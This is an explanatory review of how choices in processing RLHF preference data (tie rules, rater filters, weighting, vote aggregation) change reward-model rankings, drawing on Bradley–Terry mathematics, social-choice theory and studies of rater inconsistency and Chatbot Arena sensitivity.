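| Filter | Keep everything; drop raters who fail attention checks; drop the raters who most often disagree with others; keep only pairs where at least four of the five raters chose the same answer |
| Tie rule | Drop ties; count a tie as half a win for each answer; model a tie as a third outcome |
| Rater weighting | Equal weight per judgment; equal weight per rater; more weight for raters estimated to be reliable |
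| Aggregation rule | One majority label per pair; one training example per vote |
| Base model | Three pretrained models of similar size and accuracy |

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216 specifications. With three random seeds for each, the team would train 648 reward models.

**Incoherent and duplicate combinations.** Equal weight per rater is incompatible with majority labels. To give every rater the same total influence, the team must divide each person's weight by the number of pairs they judged. A vote from someone who judged ten pairs then outweighs four votes from people who judged 1,000 each, so the least active rater would decide most majorities. This incompatibility rules out 36 specifications.

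Other combinations are coherent but redundant. If the team keeps only pairs where four of five raters agree and then takes the majority label, no ties remain for a tie rule to handle. Reliability weights change nothing either, as long as no single rater can outvote four others. Six ways of processing the data therefore produce the same training set, and the team needs only one of them. After both steps, 55 different training sets remain out of 72. Three base models bring the total to 165 specifications and 495 reward models.

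Another doubtful combination is dropping raters who often disagree and then weighting the rest by reliability. If the reliability estimate also depends on agreement, this may penalise disagreement twice. The team could keep these specifications and flag them, as Gao and Xiao did with questionable options.

**Outcomes to record.** The team should compare how the models rank pairs of answers, not their raw scores. To measure flattery, it could write 500 pairs, each with a flattering answer and an honest correction, and record how often each model ranks the flattering one higher. It should also record how often each model's ranking differs from a reference model's on a broad set of ordinary answer pairs, in case the forks change something nobody thought to test.

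To compare held-out accuracy, the team should test every model on the same unfiltered pairs, scored in more than one way. It could also train policies for a few widely differing specifications and compare how the policies behave.

**Separating forks from seeds.** Suppose the team averages the flattery results over the three seeds for each specification, and these averages have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Suppose too that models with the same specification but different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging three runs leaves a third of the seed variance, so

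variance due to forks = variance of the averages − (seed variance / 3) = 9 − 3 = 6

The forks therefore account for a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If the team had trained only one model per specification, the seeds would have produced a spread of 3 points even if no fork had mattered. Three runs are too few to estimate the seed variance of any one specification well, but pooling the runs across all 165 gives a good estimate of the typical seed variance.

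The team can then divide the fork variance among the individual forks, as Simson and colleagues did using functional analysis of variance. In a balanced grid, the analyst averages the results for each tie rule over all the other choices, and the variance of those three averages is the tie rule's contribution. Any variance that no single fork explains comes from interactions, such as a tie rule that matters with only one base model. Removing combinations unbalances the grid, so here the team would estimate the same quantities by regression.

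Comparisons across filters and across base models need extra care. A filter that removes a third of the pairs may change the reward model just by leaving less training data. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found more spread in results when a fork's options left less overlapping data. For each filter, the team should therefore train a control model on a random subset of the same size. Each of the three base models comes from a single pretraining run, and reward models can differ when only the pretraining seed changes. A gap between two base models may therefore come from the seed rather than from their design or training data.

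To reduce the compute needed, the team can build all 55 training sets and compare them before training any models, since processing the data takes little compute compared with training. If switching between two options changes only a few labels, training a few models with each may be enough to confirm that the choice hardly matters. Short and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the training sets are anyway, because agreement between specifications means little if their data were almost identical.

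The team can also train reward models for only part of the grid. It numbers the three tie rules 0, 1 and 2, does the same for the weightings and base models, and keeps only the specifications whose three numbers add up to 0, 3 or 6. This keeps 72 of the original 216, and any two options from different forks still appear together equally often. Without the incoherent and duplicate cases, 57 specifications remain, which need 171 reward models instead of 495. However, the team can no longer fully separate the effect of a base model from an interaction between tie rules and weightings. A team that suspects such an interaction should run the full grid for those forks.

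The team should decide in advance which part of the grid to train. Simson and colleagues warn against search methods that concentrate on the best-performing settings, because the resulting sample no longer represents the grid.

Testing the whole curve would take far more compute. With 1,000 shuffled datasets, even one seed per specification would mean training 165,000 reward models. This would be feasible only with a much less compute-intensive kind of training, such as fitting just the scoring layer on top of a frozen base model. The team would also have to decide what "no effect" means for flattery. For most teams, reporting the spread and its sources would be more useful.

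### When the options answer different questions

The most serious objection to this design is that some of its options estimate different quantities. For example, dropping ties and counting them as half-wins may give different reward models for that reason alone.

Del Giudice and Gangestad proposed a way to sort such options in 2021, and Short and colleagues have built it into their guide. Options are equivalent (Type E) if the analyst has good reason to treat them as interchangeable, for example because they measure the same thing equally well. They are non-equivalent (Type N) if they measure different things or if one is clearly better, and uncertain (Type U) if nobody can tell. A multiverse meant to test one claim should include Type E options and leave out the less justified Type N ones. Type U options can be included if the analysis is exploratory.

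Short and colleagues give the example of scoring a memory test by the percentage of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a tendency to say "yes". Both are common and defensible, but they measure different things. Two options can therefore each be defensible and still not belong in the same multiverse.

Rohrer and colleagues doubt that this sorting will settle many disputes. They expect Type U to be common, because researchers are often unsure how their variables affect one another. Researchers could also label options as equivalent when the results suit them. Two research teams ran separate specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. The first concluded that any link with well-being was small. The second questioned some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.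 Running more specifications did not settle the disagreement, because the teams disagreed about which ones to include.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Rohrer and colleagues accept mixed estimands when the aim is to criticise a published result, provided that researchers could plausibly have made any of the choices. This applies to much of the work on reward models. If a developer reports that its reward model does not favour flattery without saying whose preferences it meant to capture, the full grid shows how much that omission matters. But the grid cannot establish that "people's preferences" lead to a given level of flattery, because its specifications define those preferences differently.

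For that second purpose, the team should write down an estimand and run a separate, smaller multiverse for it. Every multiverse should include the choice of base model, since no definition of people's preferences favours one pretrained model over another. The team may require the base models to be about equally accurate on fixed labels, but it should not require them to score flattery similarly, because that would remove the variation it wants to measure.

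### Whose judgment the labels are meant to capture

To write down an estimand for preference data, a team has to decide what role its raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide as representatives of the public, in which case their decision counts whether or not it matches some independent standard.

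The raters' role affects which choices make sense. Coyne considers agreement between raters a sensible check on quality when there is a standard to converge on, such as company policy or a fact. It is inappropriate when raters represent a population, because people within a population disagree. The same reasoning applies to filters that remove raters for disagreeing.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | Drop raters who often disagree? | How to combine votes |
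|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Defensible | A majority label is often enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Defensible | A majority label may be enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not defensible for a representative sample | Keep the share of votes on each side |
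| Authority | A random or representative sample | Not defensible | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a common starting point |

In the illustrative design, a team that wants to extend its designers' judgment could use all four filters, all three tie rules and majority labels, with weights either equal per judgment or based on reliability. After duplicates are removed, that leaves 19 of the 55 training sets. A team that wants to estimate what a community thinks would keep all raters or drop only those who fail attention checks. It would keep ties, because people without a preference are part of the community, give equal weight to judgments or to raters, and use one training example per vote. That leaves eight training sets, none of which is among the first team's 19.

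If the preference for flattery varies little within each group but differs sharply between groups, the result depends mainly on whose judgment the reward model is meant to capture, and developers would have to defend that choice openly. If the preference varies as much within groups as between them, even people who agree on the purpose cannot rely on a single reward model.

Coyne notes that when a majority and a minority group want very different things, both the evidence and authority roles may justify weighting votes by group. None of the grid's three weightings does that, and the team can add one only if it has recorded which groups its raters belong to. The team must therefore decide the raters' purpose before collecting data, because that purpose determines whom to recruit and what to ask them.

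Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the raters' role in each, rather than use one procedure for everything. Raters might supply evidence on whether an answer is accurate, extend the designers' judgment on its tone, and hold authority over how the model handles a contested moral question. Dropping raters who often disagree could then be defensible for the accuracy labels but not for the moral ones, even when the same people supplied both.

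## What the mathematics says about ties, weights and pooling

Analysts can work out some effects of these choices without training a model. With a few answers to one prompt and a separate score for each, the Bradley–Terry model can be solved by hand, and the solution shows which choices can change the answers' ranking. A real reward model scores many answers with shared parameters, so it will only approximate these solutions, but they describe what the data and the loss push it towards.

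### Three ways to treat a tie

Suppose raters compare answers A and C, and A gets W wins, L losses and T ties. An analyst who drops the ties fits the gap

r(A) − r(C) = log(W / L)

An analyst who counts each tie as half a win for both sides fits

r(A) − r(C) = log((W + T/2) / (L + T/2))

Arena, a comparison site then called Chatbot Arena, used the half-win rule to rank language models. In the code explained in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a decided vote adds 2 to the winner's tally and a tie adds 1 to each side's, so a tie counts as half a win for each model. The code also treats "tie" and "both bad" as the same outcome, although a reward model might need to learn different things from them.

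The third approach gives a tie its own probability. Statisticians proposed the two standard models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson, in 1967 and 1970. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(C), the Rao–Kupper model is

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
P(C wins) = σ(−d − α)
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(C wins)

and the Davidson model is

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)
P(C wins) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)
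P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

The parameters α and ν control how common ties are, and each model reduces to Bradley–Terry when its parameter is zero. Both models make ties most likely when the scores are close. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that the two models start from different considerations. Rao and Kupper's formula shifts the Bradley–Terry curve by α, so a small lead in score often produces a tie. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the two answers' strengths, as an axiom of choice theory requires, and Rao and Kupper's model violates that axiom.

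This difference determines whether dropping ties is harmless. Under Davidson's model, wins divided by losses equals e^d for any ν, so an analyst who drops ties still recovers the true gap, given enough data. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. Suppose the true gap is 1 and equally good answers tie half the time, which means α = log 3. A then wins 47.5% of the votes and loses 10.9%. Dropping ties gives a gap of 1.47, and counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives 0.77.

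Datasets without a tie option have the same problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when they have no preference but must pick a response. On average, this splits the hidden ties equally, so the fitted gap is again 0.77 instead of 1. In this example, the fitted gap is never more than 0.51 below the true gap, but small gaps shrink by the largest proportion (about a quarter). Raters may not choose at random, though. If undecided raters tend to pick the longer answer, the labels will contain a preference for length that those raters would not have expressed if they could have chosen a tie.

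### A reversal between answers that never meet

Suppose that raters compare A with C and B with C, 100 times each, but never compare A with B.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| B against C | 60 | 30 | 10 |

If C's score is zero, the four methods give these scores:

| Tie rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.10 | 0.69 | A |
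| Half a win each | 0.41 | 0.62 | B |
| Davidson, one ν for both comparisons | 0.64 | 0.99 | B |
| Rao–Kupper, one α for both comparisons | 0.40 | 0.88 | B |

If we drop ties, A wins 30 of 40 votes (75%) and B wins 60 of 90 (67%). If we count each tie as half a win, A scores 60 points out of 100 and B scores 65. Dropping ties removes 60 votes in which raters saw no difference between A and C, but only 10 in which they saw none between B and C.

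Davidson's model gives the same ranking here as counting each tie as half a win because all comparisons share one ν. The best fit must match each answer's points (its wins plus half its ties), so if two answers have faced the same opponent equally often, the one with more points gets the higher score. If the analyst gave each comparison its own ν, the model would return 1.10 and 0.69, the same as dropping the ties.

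The shared ν also fits these data badly. It predicts ties in about 36% of the votes on A and C and 34% of those on B and C, but the actual figures are 60% and 10%. How an analyst should treat the ties depends on why raters so often failed to separate A from C. If the two answers were about equally good, the ties are evidence that A is only slightly better than C, and B's lead is justified. If raters chose a tie because they could not follow a technical answer, the ties are weak evidence about quality, and dropping them is easier to defend.

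The two tie models can also rank A and B differently. If B's record were 55 wins, 36 losses and 9 ties, half-wins and Davidson would put A narrowly ahead, but Rao–Kupper would still put B ahead.

With only two answers, none of these rules can reverse the order, because adding T/2 to both wins and losses doesn't change which is larger, and both tie models give the higher score to the answer with more wins. Ties change only the size of the gap between the scores. A reversal requires at least three answers and gaps that change by different amounts, which in this design requires unequal tie rates. If A and B had tied with C equally often, all four methods would have ranked them the same way.

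Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so this exact triangle may be rare in them. But reward models routinely make indirect comparisons, because they learn from one set of pairs and score answers that nobody compared. If one style of answer produces more ties than another, the tie rule can affect which style scores higher.

### Weights that change the winner

When there are only two answers, changing the rater weights can reverse their order, but changing the tie rule cannot. Suppose raters in group G prefer answer X to answer Y 60% of the time, and raters in group H do so 20% of the time.

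G has 70% of the weight: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% for X
G has 80% of the weight: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% for X

Y gets the higher score in the first case and X in the second. The order changes when G has exactly 75% of the weight.

Both weightings can come from the same data. If 70 raters from G make 12 judgments each and 30 raters from H make 7 each, G has 70% of the raters but 80% of the judgments (840 of 1,050). Weighting raters equally then favours Y, while weighting judgments equally favours X.

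The score gap between X and Y moves only from −0.08 to 0.08. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty would barely change. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so it would switch from Y to X if these were the two best candidates. A majority label based on many votes would also switch.

Weighting raters by reliability can widen the difference if the analyst measures reliability by agreement with the majority. When Y has the majority, H's raters agree with it 80% of the time and G's only 40%. Weighting each group by its agreement rate reduces support for X from 48% to about 42%. When X has the majority, the same method gives G more weight and raises support for X from 52% to about 57%. The difference therefore grows from four points to about 15. In practice, analysts would measure agreement over many questions, which would weaken the effect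 unless the groups also disagreed on the others.

### One score for raters who disagree

Most reward models receive no information about who made each judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". A rater's identity is one example, and so is the instruction the rater was following. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such pooled data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

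Borda(a) = the average, over all other answers b, of the share of judgments that prefer a to b

(Their own definition also compares each answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

The reason lies in how the loss reaches its minimum. At that point, the total of an answer's predicted win rates equals the total of its actual win rates:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

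Raising r(a) raises the left-hand side, so answers with higher actual totals must get higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, each answer's score can vary freely, and every pair is compared equally often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers in which this ranking differs from both the majority's ranking and the ranking by average utility. Utility here measures how much a rater values an answer.

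| Answer | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer answer a to both b and c, and 90% prefer b to c. The average win rates are 60% for a, 65% for b and 25% for c. The fitted Bradley–Terry model scores b at 1.17, a at 1.03 and c at zero. The reward model would rank b first, although most raters prefer a and a's average utility is more than twice b's. Answer b leads because of its large margin over c, which only 10% of raters rank first.

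The order also depends on which pairs the team shows to raters. If they compare a with b more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, a ranks first, even though no preferences have changed. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that annotation pipelines may oversample long or controversial answers, which changes the implicit voting rule. If the Bradley–Terry model described the raters exactly, these frequencies would not matter with enough data, because every pair would be consistent with the same scores. Analysts can also change how much each comparison counts after collecting the data, by weighting it. LMArena's *arena rank*, the code behind Arena's leaderboards, gives extra weight to comparisons that involve less-tested models.

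Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by average utility if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails when a minority cares much more about one kind of answer than everyone else does. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from high-income students, who slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot then gives less of that information, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. But giving strong preferences more weight would also favour small groups with extreme views.

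Comparisons may not show which answer has the higher average utility, however many are collected. Suppose half the raters value answer Q at 3 and the other half at −1, while everyone values P at zero. Q then has the higher average utility. If the two halves instead value Q at 1 and −3, P has the higher average. The votes split evenly in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two populations using the comparisons alone. A team that wants to estimate average utility must collect other data, such as ratings of how much each answer matters to the rater.

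### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Analysts can switch from Borda count to another voting rule by changing the labels. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, study the case where several people judge each pair and the analyst replaces their votes with one majority label. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks an answer by how many others it beats in majority votes. In the example above, a beats both other answers and comes first. Training on every vote favours b instead, so the choice of aggregation rule alone changes the winner.

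If one answer beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the Copeland rule always ranks it first. It does this by ignoring the size of each majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. That may be acceptable if a team wants to capture what most people would choose, but not if it wants the model to reflect how divided people are.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary RLHF works well despite breaking most of the standard requirements for voting rules. They argue that in practice each pair usually has at most one vote, so every recorded preference is all or nothing, and the reward model can find the Condorcet winner. However, this is only the winner among the recorded votes. If a different, randomly chosen rater judged each pair in the example, a would win both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A neural network may also average over similar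 pairs, which brings back the pooled percentages and with them the Borda problem.

Borda count can also reward raters who misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who like a best could put a first by claiming to prefer c to b, which would cut b's average win rate from 65% to 35%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods under which nobody gains by lying. One takes a separate vote on each decision the system will face, and the other follows the preferences of one randomly chosen participant. The proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers.

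If honesty is not a concern, they show how to find the system that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with optional limits on the harm to any person or group. The designer must state the weights openly, and the method needs separate preferences for each person or group, so it cannot use anonymous votes.

With the same weights, averaging utilities can give a different result from averaging votes. Suppose the members of each group share one set of scores, and noise in individual judgments explains why 60% of G's votes and 20% of H's favour X over Y. Under Bradley–Terry, X's score minus Y's is then 0.41 for G and −1.39 for H. If G has a weight of 76% and H has 24%, the pooled votes favour X by 50.4% to 49.6%, but the average score gap is −0.02, which favours Y. H has more influence on the average gap than on the pooled vote because its members choose more consistently, and under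 Bradley–Terry more consistent choices count as a stronger preference. That may be wrong if H's raters were just more careful.

Two-way comparisons also hide how raters would rank the full set of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that three-way comparisons are necessary when raters differ in unrecorded ways. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent and answered at random. If raters ranked all three answers, Y would always come second in the divided population but only a third of the time in the indifferent one.

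*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) generalises the point and treats loss functions as implicit voting rules. The review lists 18 open problems, including how to audit a learned rule and certify that it has the properties its designers wanted.

### Why near-certain preferences cause instability

In the Bradley–Terry model, any two comparisons with a shared answer determine a third, because the odds multiply:

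odds(A over B) = odds(A over C) × odds(C over B)

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that the third prediction becomes unstable when the first two are nearly certain and point in opposite directions. In their example, the data show that A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. The odds are 99 and 1/49, so A should beat B about 67% of the time. Now suppose two reward models learn the first figure slightly wrong, one as 98.01% and the other as 99.99%. The first predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper prints 96% for the second, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

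The instability arises because odds change quickly near certainty. Moving from 50% to 51% barely changes the odds, but moving from 98.01% to 99.99% multiplies them by about 200. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every model in which probabilities depend smoothly on score differences has this weakness, so replacing Bradley–Terry with a similar formula would not remove it.

Even a few ties can then matter. Suppose A has 97 wins, one loss and two ties against C. Dropping the ties gives odds of 97, and counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 98/2 = 49. If C still beats B 2% of the time, the predicted chance that A beats B is 66% with ties dropped and 50% with ties counted as half-wins, although the two rules treat only two votes in 100 differently.

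Strong amplification occurs only with unusual combinations of probabilities. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, a small change in the first probability changes the third by more than twice as much in about 7% of all possible combinations, and by more than ten times as much in about 0.3%. Real data may not be spread evenly over those combinations, and some processing choices make the unstable ones more common. Keeping only unanimous pairs removes evidence of disagreement. Majority labels turn a 60% preference into a 100% one, and the fitted gap between the two scores can then keep growing until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it. Direct comparisons between A and B would limit this instability, so the risk is greatest for answers unlike any that raters compared.

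### How close real data are to a reversal

These results show what an analyst should look for, but not how often real preference data lie near a reversal. In the tie example, A won three decided votes for every one it lost, B won two for every one it lost, and B tied with C 10% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win puts B ahead only if A tied with C more than 40% of the time. A difference in tie rates that large might be common between some kinds of answer and absent between others. The choice of weights can reverse the ranking only if the two groups favour different answers and the plausible weightings fall on both sides of the crossover point.

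Disagreement and close calls appear to be common, which is necessary but not sufficient for many of these reversals. Raters often disagreed in the MultiPref dataset, for example, but the rate of disagreement does not show whether they split along group lines. Liu and colleagues cite measurements from ten reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which many pairs had an average score gap close to zero.

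Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the same dataset, which combines helpfulness judgments with harmlessness judgments. They trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. Differences between answers explained an estimated 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Pooling the two sets added hidden disagreement, but these percentages do not show how many answers would change rank under another rule.

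Counting the reversals would not settle the question either. Answers that change places easily often have similar scores, so many individual reversals would matter little. A small but consistent shift across thousands of pairs, such as towards longer answers, could matter more, because a policy in training can exploit it on every prompt. To measure either effect, analysts have to apply the competing rules to real votes, using datasets that preserve the ties and the raters' identities.

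## Studies of the labels: what changes when raters or votes are removed

Some studies examine the labels without training a reward model. They remove raters or votes from real datasets, or collect the labels again in another format, and check what changes.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

Dropping unreliable raters requires a measure of reliability, and using agreement with other raters penalises minority views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, instead checked whether raters agree with themselves. They start from a long-standing finding in survey research that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If a rater gives the same response two very different scores, at least one is a poor guide to what the rater values.

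They looked for repeated judgments in two datasets. In PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to language models about topics of their choice and rated the responses with a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

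Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated, with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has fewer close matches. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

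The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by nearly everyone, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves consider only three of the pairs equivalent. The other four account for about two-thirds of the 240 inconsistencies. In one of those four, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set, so a careful rater should score some similar prompts differently. Raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in only 31 cases.

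The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The largest differences came from technical requests. For two differently worded prompts about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and one person gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second. Only 5% gave scores that far apart for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but most people rated both close to zero, which left little room for a gap.

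Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the PRISM figure, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, as raters are meant to do. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with the same 0.9 cut-off, the pool contains 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference.

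Ghafouri and colleagues looked most closely at 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, response and model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. After typing "Hello", one rater gave the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four to misreading or confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because the team selected these cases for their large gaps, they do not show how often raters scored identical responses similarly.

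The team treats these ratings as coming from separate occasions, but some probably came from the same turn. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that at every turn after the first in a PRISM conversation, participants rated two new responses from the same model. Several of the published examples follow a remark specific to one conversation, such as thanks for investment advice. A participant is unlikely to have typed such a remark twice and received the same reply word for word. More likely, the model produced the same reply twice in one turn and the rater saw both copies together. Scores of 100 and 50 for identical replies are still strange, but the rater may have felt obliged to pick a winner.

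Other results suggest that these ratings contain a good deal of stable information. Li and colleagues had language models predict each person's harm ratings for 50 prompts from ratings of the other 100. GPT-4.1's average error was 25 points when it saw the group's average ratings and 20 when it saw that person's own ratings. Some of that improvement may come from learning how strict each person is, but purely random ratings would have given no improvement. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for a blind comparison. The participants preferred a model tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings to the same model without that tuning, although the tuned model was also wordier and more sycophantic.

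### Dropping the less consistent raters

The best-known results of Ghafouri and colleagues concern what happens when an analyst removes inconsistent raters. The filter behind them does not use the near-duplicate pairs. The team sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which three language models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

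inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the rater's scores in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random from everything they rated. Most raters averaged below 1. The team then split the raters at the median.

The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. To see how this would affect labels, the team repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), while drawing only from the less consistent half changed the labels of 11 prompts.

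The abstract reports larger effects, with filtering flipping 18.6% of majority labels and shifting mean ratings by over 13 points. The appendix does not explain how the 18.6% was calculated. Adding the 17 and the 11 gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the figure may combine the results of two opposite filters. The 13.2 points are the difference in mean rating between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half that.

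Changing 11% of labels would still be a large effect for a filter that many analysts would consider reasonable. However, PluriHarms favours borderline prompts by design, and their labels change easily. Dropping a random half of the raters would probably change some of them too, but the paper does not report that comparison.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Suppose a theme contains both a question about the warning signs of self-harm and a request for methods. A rater who scores them 10 and 95 has distinguished between them, but gets a higher ratio than a rater who scores both 90, and so is more likely to be removed by the filter.

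Strict raters may also look consistent because they have little room to vary. A rater who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never produce a 15-point gap between near-duplicates. The ratio is meant to correct for this by comparing each rater with their own usual spread, and it does so for someone who uses a narrow range throughout. It fails when scores pile up at the top of the scale in some themes only, as in this invented example:

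| Rater | Scores for five milder prompts | Scores for five prompts in a harmful theme | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.38 |
| Strict | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.06 |

The strict rater considers every prompt 40 points more harmful than the lenient rater does, but the scale stops at 100. Both raters are perfectly consistent, and their ratios would be equal without this limit, but the limit reduces the strict rater's ratio to about a sixth of the lenient rater's.

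This could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness (a correlation of −0.65 between raters' ratios and their mean harm ratings). Lenient raters get the same advantage at the bottom of the scale in mild themes, so the net effect depends on the mix of prompts. The paper's robustness checks vary the similarity cut-off, the size of the gap and the weighting of raters, but do not test for this. Someone with the data could simulate raters who have fixed opinions and differ only in strictness, limit their scores to the range 0 to 100, and see how much of the correlation appears.

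The ratio depends mostly on things other than the rater. In the team's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, and differences between raters account for only about 11%. Raters' demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of it. Dropping a rater's scores only in the themes where they vary most would therefore fit the evidence better than dropping the rater entirely.

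### Inattention, noise models and the untested step

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is that the raters were simply not paying attention, which clearer tasks and ordinary quality checks would fix. They reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and perform consistently on clear-cut items, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. However, the paper gives no separate figures for those raters, and the team attributes some of the 44 PRISM cases to inattention or confusion. The effect of wording is harder to explain by inattention alone, because a distracted rater should be about as erratic on one topic as on another.

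Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for example by giving each rater their own parameters. The team accepts that such models exist but argues that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. In their view, the analyst should discard a response if the rater had no preference, but ask a better question if the preference depends on wording. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which a standard noise model handles badly. The first argument is stronger, because a model that estimates how strict each rater is could easily account for a 13-point difference in strictness.

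Pairwise data removes that difference. If one rater scores every response 13 points higher than another, both still prefer the same response in each pair. The filter's main effect would therefore matter for a model trained on absolute harm ratings, but much less for a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparisons. Erratic scoring would matter for both. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether such filtering or weighting improves reward models "remains an open empirical question".

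### Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking, whereas analysts usually choose a filter first and then see what changes. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one score, to public votes from Chatbot Arena and similar sites, counting ties as half-wins.

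Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they approximate. They first fit the model to all the votes and pick two closely ranked models. They then use calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two scores, and assume that the contributions add up:

gap after removal ≈ current gap − sum of the removed votes' contributions

A vote pulls on the scores in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the predicted probability of a win. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning therefore pulls almost twice as hard as a loss at even odds. Huang and colleagues select the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, remove them, and refit the scores exactly to check that the order changes. Some votes have a large effect only when removed together, so the search can miss a smaller set that would also change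 the order.

In Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both of them versions of GPT-4. Both votes were surprising losses by one of the two to much weaker models. Further down, removing a single vote swapped the tenth and eleventh models. The team also deleted 1% of each dataset at random, 100 times over:

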